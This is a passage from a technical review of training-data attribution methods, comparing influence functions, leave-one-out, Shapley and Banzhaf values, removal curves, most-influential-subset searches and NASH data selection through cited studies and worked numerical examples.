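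Adding up scores close to zero would not have predicted this collapse. The comparison is loose because the deletion experiment used eight passes over the data, while the scores covered only 100 steps. The worked examples were also the only training data in the same format as the test problems. Still, randomly removing 1 percent of the data would almost never remove nearly every example of one type.

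### Removing one example at a time

Tests that remove a single example do not depend on whether the effects of different examples add up. However, the effect of one removal is hard to measure, because it is usually much smaller than the effect of changing the random seed.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 Wikipedia passages and chose 50 at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they fine-tuned GPT-2 once on all the passages and once without each chosen passage, for 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed used the same initial weights and the same batches, except that one batch was missing the removed passage. Matching the runs this way cancels some of the training noise, and averaging over the seeds reduces the rest.

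The researchers then measured how well two influence methods ranked the 50 effects for each of 487 queries. Both methods store compressed gradients so that they can answer many queries quickly. LoRIF, the researchers' own method, compresses the gradients further than LoGRA, an earlier method, which lets it keep more detail in the same space. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

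Influence functions are meant to estimate these effects, so interactions between removed examples can't explain why the correlations are so far below 1. The shortfall must come from errors in the estimates or from noise that remained after averaging. Li and colleagues don't separate the two, so the correlations may somewhat understate the methods' accuracy.

On the standard test, which used random halves of a much larger set of 232,585 passages, LoRIF's LDS was 0.343 and LoGRA's was 0.312, so the two ranked in the same order in both tests. EK-FAC did better, at 0.394, but took 20 hours to score queries that the other two scored in a few minutes. Repeatedly retraining models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues instead checked whether one extra training step on the highest-scoring examples made the target answer more likely. This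 tests whether a method finds useful examples, but gives little evidence of what would happen if someone removed them.

### How much of the error comes from estimation

A low LDS can mean that the effects are not additive, or that the method estimated the scores badly. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by improving the estimate while keeping the rule, the model and the subsets the same.

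Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, did this with networks small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each eight pixels wide and eight high. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each, or about 5,000 runs. They then calculated influence scores with the exact Hessian and with four increasingly simple approximations:

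- the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network itself
- the same matrix without the interactions between layers
- EK-FAC, which also simplifies the curvature within each layer
- K-FAC, a cruder version of EK-FAC

The LDS generally fell with each simplification, but which one lowered it most depended on how long the network had trained. In an eight-layer network after 10 passes over the data, switching from the exact Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused about 72 percent of the total drop in LDS. After 1,000 passes, that switch caused only 5 percent of the drop, while ignoring the interactions between layers caused 47 percent.

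Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to larger models or other kinds of network. They discarded directions with very little curvature when inverting the matrices, and didn't test how much this affected the results.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it over a few hundred iterations. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, though averaging over several trained models contributed to the 0.6.

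Wang and colleagues also examined why accuracy matters so much. Parameters move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so these directions have a large effect on influence scores. When they were left out, the LDS fell considerably. Standard iterative methods converge last in these directions, so stopping early loses information needed to compute the scores.

In these experiments, a substantial part of the error came from poor estimates of leave-one-out effects, so it is risky to reject a rule because one implementation of it has a low LDS.

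### Influence scores against Shapley and Banzhaf values

There is almost no direct evidence on whether influence scores do better on this test than Shapley or Banzhaf values. The studies above mostly compare gradient-based methods with one another. The *dattri* benchmark (2024), which tests many attribution methods with the same code, leaves out the game-theoretic ones. Li and colleagues describe Data Shapley and datamodels as a separate family of methods for related but different questions, and don't test them either. No published study appears to have calculated both influence scores and explicit Shapley or Banzhaf values for the same large network and reported the LDS of each.

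The closest substitute for a direct comparison is the one between TRAK and linear datamodels, because the coefficients of a linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the data are close to Banzhaf values. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a gradient-based method can match these coefficients when both have a limited number of training runs, but don't show how it would compare with exact Banzhaf values. Heidari and colleagues found that summed Shapley values predicted results for new subsets only slightly better than a linear datamodel did, but their test covered one task and included no influence scores.

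Even where theory favors one rule, estimation error could easily matter more than the choice of rule. If random errors in the estimated Banzhaf values are as large as the differences between the values, the correlation falls to about 71 percent of its level with exact values. A fair comparison must therefore give each method the same amount of computation and test several removal sizes.

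## Tests on groups chosen by the scores

People who use attribution scores to change a model usually delete the highest-scoring examples, or keep only those, and then retrain. The result is harder to predict than the effect of random removal, because the examples that score highest for a behavior tend to resemble one another. Random removal usually leaves at least one copy of a duplicated document, but deleting from the top of a ranking can remove every copy or all but one, and the retrained model may behave completely differently in those two cases.

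Researchers usually show the results as a *removal curve*. They delete examples in order of score, retrain after each deletion and plot the outcome. A steep early fall means the ranking put important examples first.

Redundancy makes these curves hard to interpret. Suppose a model's accuracy depends on 20 documents. Ten are copies stating a fact that 80 percent of the test questions depend on. Each of the other ten is the only source for another 2 percent of the questions. A copy has a Shapley value of 0.08, a Banzhaf value of about 0.0016 and a leave-one-out effect of 0, while each unique document scores 0.02 under all three rules. The copies therefore come first in the deletion order under the Shapley ranking, and the unique documents come first under the other two.

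| Documents deleted | Accuracy lost, Shapley order | Accuracy lost, Banzhaf or leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 points | 10 points |
| 9 | 0 points | 18 points |
| 10 | 80 points | 20 points |
| 15 | 90 points | 20 points |

Which ranking looks better depends on where the test stops. The curves use only the order of the scores, so they don't show whether a rule predicted the size of the loss. They can also be identical for rules that disagree. In the running example, the three rules disagree about the copies' scores, but they all rank example 3 first, and deleting it ends the behavior.

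### Removal curves on real data

Ghorbani and Zou drew removal curves for Shapley values in 2019. They trained one logistic regression to predict breast cancer and another to predict skin cancer, each on the records of 1,000 patients, half of whom developed the disease. Accuracy on other patients fell when they removed the training records with the highest Shapley values first, and rose when they started with the lowest. The skin cancer model's accuracy could not fall far, since it began at only 56.4 percent.

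One test compared Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and random order as ways to choose new patients to add to a cancer model's training data. A second model, trained on the scores of the existing patients, predicted the scores of 2,000 new candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted Shapley values improved the cancer model more than adding them at random or by predicted leave-one-out scores. This result depends on both the scores themselves and how well the second model predicts each kind.

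A broader comparison came from Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*. They tried to replicate tests of a Shapley variant that separates accuracy on an example's own class from accuracy on the other classes, and added the Banzhaf value and the least core. They used nine classification datasets with 128 or 500 training examples each and repeated every experiment 20 times on the same split of the data.

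The Banzhaf value was best at finding highly influential examples. With logistic regression, its curves fell more sharply at the start than the class-wise variant's on eight of the nine datasets. The ninth had seven classes of very unequal size. The least core did poorly on several datasets, though it matched the Banzhaf value on one.

One reason for this success may be that deleting examples in order of Banzhaf value doesn't remove copies first, as in the 20-document example. But leave-one-out doesn't remove copies first either, and it did worse. Deleting one of 500 training examples seldom changes a model's accuracy, so most leave-one-out scores were probably tied at or near zero.

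Estimation error also affected the comparison. Semmler and de Benito Delgado found that no example stayed among the top-ranked in all 20 runs for ordinary Shapley values or Beta Shapley. The split was fixed and the logistic regression was deterministic, so the rankings changed only because each run sampled different subsets. The Banzhaf rankings were generally more stable, even though they used only about a hundredth as many evaluations of v as the other semivalue methods. The Banzhaf estimates were still far from settled, and accurate scores could require up to 100 times more samples by one published bound. The curves show that Banzhaf estimates were more useful than Shapley estimates, but exact Shapley values might have done better.

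Semmler and de Benito Delgado's confidence intervals were wider than the original study's and tended to widen as more data was deleted, so the later parts of the curves are weaker evidence. The ranking of methods could also depend on the summary statistic. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the original study's measure of the fall in accuracy ranked the Shapley value above the Banzhaf value, but a version that compared each curve with random deletion and gave less weight to noisy steps reversed their order.

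The scores did not always work for other models. When Semmler and de Benito Delgado used scores from logistic regression to delete data from a neural network's training set, the Banzhaf value again did better on eight of nine datasets. When they trained gradient-boosted decision trees instead, every method was ineffective on five of the nine, so one kind of model may be able to do without a group that another kind needs.

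The Banzhaf value was also poor at finding examples with deliberately corrupted labels, while ordinary Shapley values usually did at least as well as the class-wise variant. So a rule that is good at identifying examples whose deletion harms the model can still be bad at finding those whose deletion would help it.

### The most influential group

A removal curve shows how much the outcome changes when the highest-ranked examples are removed, but not the largest change that removing the same number of examples could cause. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the group of at most k examples whose removal changes an outcome most in a chosen direction. Checking every group is rarely feasible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and checking them all would take about 200 days at a microsecond each.

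The usual shortcut is to calculate an influence score for each example and take the k highest. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail even in linear regression, where influence functions have a reputation for accuracy. One reason is that the scores ignore *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted line toward itself. If an example has leverage h, the true effect of removing it is

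influence estimate / (1 − h)

An example with a leverage of 0.5 therefore has twice its estimated effect. The estimates are always too small in this setting, an error that Koh and co-authors also reported in 2019. Because the error differs between examples, the estimates can rank examples incorrectly even when they correlate well with the true effects overall.

Dividing by 1 − h gives exact leave-one-out effects, but adding these up can still mispredict the effect of removing a group. Hu and colleagues call one cause *amplification*. If c copies of an example each have leverage h, removing all of them has

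c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For four copies with a leverage of 0.2 each, the ratio is 16, whereas adding up the scores gives 4. Each copy looks unimportant because the other three hold the fit in place.

The other cause is *cancellation*, in which removing an extra example undoes part of the change. Suppose removing example j raises a prediction by 5, removing example i raises it by 1, and removing both raises it by 4. Both scores are positive, so the shortcut might select both examples, but removing only j raises the prediction more.

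An *adaptive greedy* search removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, recalculates the scores and repeats. It can avoid cancellation because it rescores i after removing j. Hu and colleagues prove that, in the cancellation setting they analyze, the search finds the best group of up to two examples, provided that this group includes the example with the largest individual effect. The search can still fail under amplification. If the best group is a cluster of similar examples with small individual effects, the search may start by removing an example outside the cluster, which it never restores.

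Hu and colleagues compared the two searches on a linear regression for the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network for handwritten digits. In all three, the adaptive search found groups with a larger average effect at every group size, and its groups had the larger effect on more of the individual test points. But it requires more training. With five models per step, as in the neural network experiment, removing 50 examples one at a time would take 250 training runs, so Hu and colleagues used approximations to reduce the number.

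### A small case of masking

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) calls an example *masked* if it belongs to the most influential group of size k but isn't among the k examples with the highest individual scores. Masking can occur with just five data points, for example when the model predicts y = θx and the aim is to lower θ as much as possible by removing two of them.

| Point | x | y | Fall in θ if removed alone |
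|---|---|---|---|
| P (two copies) | 3 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Q (two copies) | 1 | 11 | 0.26 |
| R | 2 | 1 | −0.90 |

Least squares gives θ = Σxy/Σx² = 120/24 = 5. The two copies of Q rank highest by individual score, but removing them lowers θ by only 0.55. An adaptive search removes one Q and then one P, which has become the better choice, and lowers θ by 0.64. The best pair to remove is the two copies of P, which lowers θ by 1.00, to 24/6 = 4. Each copy of P masks the other's effect, because the copy that remains keeps θ close to its own slope of 16/3.

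The additive predictions for the two copies of P are far too small. Their exact leave-one-out effects sum to 0.40, and their influence-function estimates of 0.125 each sum to 0.25, a quarter of the true effect.

Konrad and Kuschnig show how to find the best group without trying them all. If r = y − 5x is the distance of a point above the fitted line, removing a group S lowers θ by exactly

Σ xr over the members of S / Σ x² over the remaining points

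The members' contributions to the top of the fraction simply add up. The interaction comes from the bottom, which shrinks as points leave. The algorithm therefore gives each point the score

xr + ηx²

where η is a guess at the largest possible fall. It takes the k highest scores, calculates the actual fall for that group and uses the result as the next η.

In the example, η starts at 0, so P scores 3 and Q scores 6. The algorithm picks the two copies of Q and finds a fall of 0.55. With η = 0.55, P scores 7.9 and Q scores 6.5, so it switches to the copies of P and finds a fall of 1.00. With η = 1, the scores are 12 and 7, so the algorithm keeps the same choice and stops. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final group is always the best of its size for outcomes of this form.

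In simulations small enough to check every group, the algorithm always found the best one, while the greedy search sometimes didn't. Choosing 100,000 examples out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

Konrad and Kuschnig also reanalyzed seven randomized trials of small loans. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect in two of them, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. In the trial from Mongolia, the best group to remove for lowering the estimate changed sharply at one group size. The greedy search could not undo its earlier choices, so it fell further short of the largest possible change as the groups grew. In most other datasets, it came close to the largest possible change but often chose different examples. A greedy search can therefore be a fair guide to how fragile a result is, but it is less reliable for identifying which data are responsible.

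The exact method works for least-squares estimates of a single coefficient and similar outcomes. No exact formula gives the effect of removing training data on a neural network, so a search there would have to rely on approximations or retraining.

### Scoring a group by the information it provides

Another approach gives the whole group one score. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) defines a group's *information loss* as the increase in uncertainty about the model's output for a query when the group is missing from the training data.

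A trained network gives a single output, with no measure of uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to every prediction. In their version, examples are closely related if the network's outputs for them have similar gradients. The information loss from removing a group S is

½ ln(variance without S / variance with all the data)

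Suppose the training set consists of two copies of an example closely related to the query. Let the query's variance before training and the noise variance of each training label both be 1. With m copies, the query's variance after training is 1/(1 + m). Removing one copy raises it from 1/3 to 1/2, an information loss of 0.20. Removing both raises it to 1, a loss of 0.55, more than twice as much. The group score therefore accounts for redundancy that a sum of individual scores would miss.

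Calculating this loss requires nearly the whole dataset. Tailor and colleagues approximate it with *information gain*, which is the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. They build the group greedily, each time adding the example with the largest value of

c² / (σ² + s)

Here c is the covariance between the candidate's output and the query's, s is the candidate's variance and σ² is the noise variance. Both c and s are calculated given the examples already chosen. Once the group contains one copy of a document, the remaining copies have a smaller c and rank lower, so the group becomes more varied.

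Information gain does not always have diminishing returns, contrary to what Tailor and colleagues state, because training examples can be complementary. Suppose one example measures f + g and another measures g alone, where f is the query's output and g is independent of it. The second measurement gives no information about f by itself, but it helps to separate f from g once the first is available. If every variance is 1, the first measurement lowers the variance of f from 1 to 0.67, and adding the second lowers it to 0.60. Diminishing returns would guarantee that the greedy group achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible gain, so this guarantee needs an extra condition that rules out such cases.

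The scores also ignore labels, because the variance in this kind of Gaussian process depends only on the inputs. Two examples with the same input and opposite labels get the same score, so the method can find data that reduced uncertainty about an answer, but it doesn't show which answer each example supported. Tailor and colleagues report competitive performance in removing top-ranked groups, finding deliberately planted examples and choosing small training sets.

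### Keeping the highest-scoring examples

Data selection, the opposite of removal, keeps only the highest-scoring examples for training, so redundant examples waste places in the training set. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* gives two reasons why the resulting set may be no better than a random one.

The first is that a single score doesn't show which test points an example helps with. The paper describes two training examples that had the same overall Shapley value, 0.0036, even though their values for individual test points had a correlation of only 0.18. The second is that adding up scores gives an example full credit for helping with test points that others in the group already help with, even though an example that helps with different points would be more useful.

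The paper's remedy, called NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each training example and each test point. This requires almost no extra computation, because measuring accuracy already involves checking every test point. For any selection of training examples, let s(q) be the sum of their Shapley values for test point q. NASH chooses the selection that maximizes

Σ [1 − exp(−λ s(q))], summed over the test points

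The constant λ controls how quickly extra help for the same test point loses value. The method selects examples one at a time.

The three-client example that Wang and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem shows how this works. Clients 1 and 2 both have data from sources A and B, and client 3 has data from source C. For test points from A or B, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2. For points from C, client 3 has a value of 1. With λ = 1 and one test point per source, the possible pairs compare as follows.

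| Clients kept | s for A, B, C | Plain sum | NASH objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.26 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2 | 1.42 | 1 |

The plain sums are tied, but NASH prefers a pair that covers all three sources.

The argument for using Shapley values in this way assumes that each training example either only ever helps or only ever harms a given test point. Under this assumption, the model tends to get a test point right when s(q) is above some threshold. In a check on one dataset, a typical training example violated the assumption in about one of every 4,000 sampled cases. The rate is low partly because adding one example seldom changes a prediction, and cases with no change can't violate the assumption.

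In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, including a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, NASH selected better training sets than ordinary Shapley values, random choice and the other methods tested, at every selection size. With wrong labels added to the data, ordinary Shapley selection improved relative to the alternatives, but NASH remained ahead. NASH also improved selection with Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Even with NASH, leave-one-out scores remained weaker than Shapley or Banzhaf scores.

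NASH can't account for redundancy among the training examples behind a single answer. With two pairs of substitutes and only one query, all four examples have the same Shapley value, so any two give the same NASH objective, whether or not they produce the behavior. Averages over many test points can hide this weakness, but it matters to someone who wants to explain or preserve one behavior.

### Strengths and gaps in the evidence

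The table combines these results with those from earlier tests.

| Rule | Has done well | Has done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and influence functions | Predicting small random removals, when the estimates are accurate | Predicting the removal of clusters of similar examples |
| Shapley value | Finding wrong labels; selecting data when many labels are wrong | Selecting from clean data; ranking examples consistently from limited samples |
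| Banzhaf value | Finding examples whose removal does the most damage in small datasets | Finding wrong labels in some tests |
| Least core | Removing high-scoring data in Yan and Procaccia's tests | The same task on several datasets in the 2024 replication |

Hu and colleagues, like Konrad and Kuschnig, tested their searches against simpler influence methods, but not against groups chosen by Shapley or Banzhaf values. The removal curves above come from small datasets, with at most 1,000 training examples. Each rule also chose its own group to remove, so the curves don't show which rule best predicts the loss from deleting a group chosen some other way, such as all the data from one supplier.
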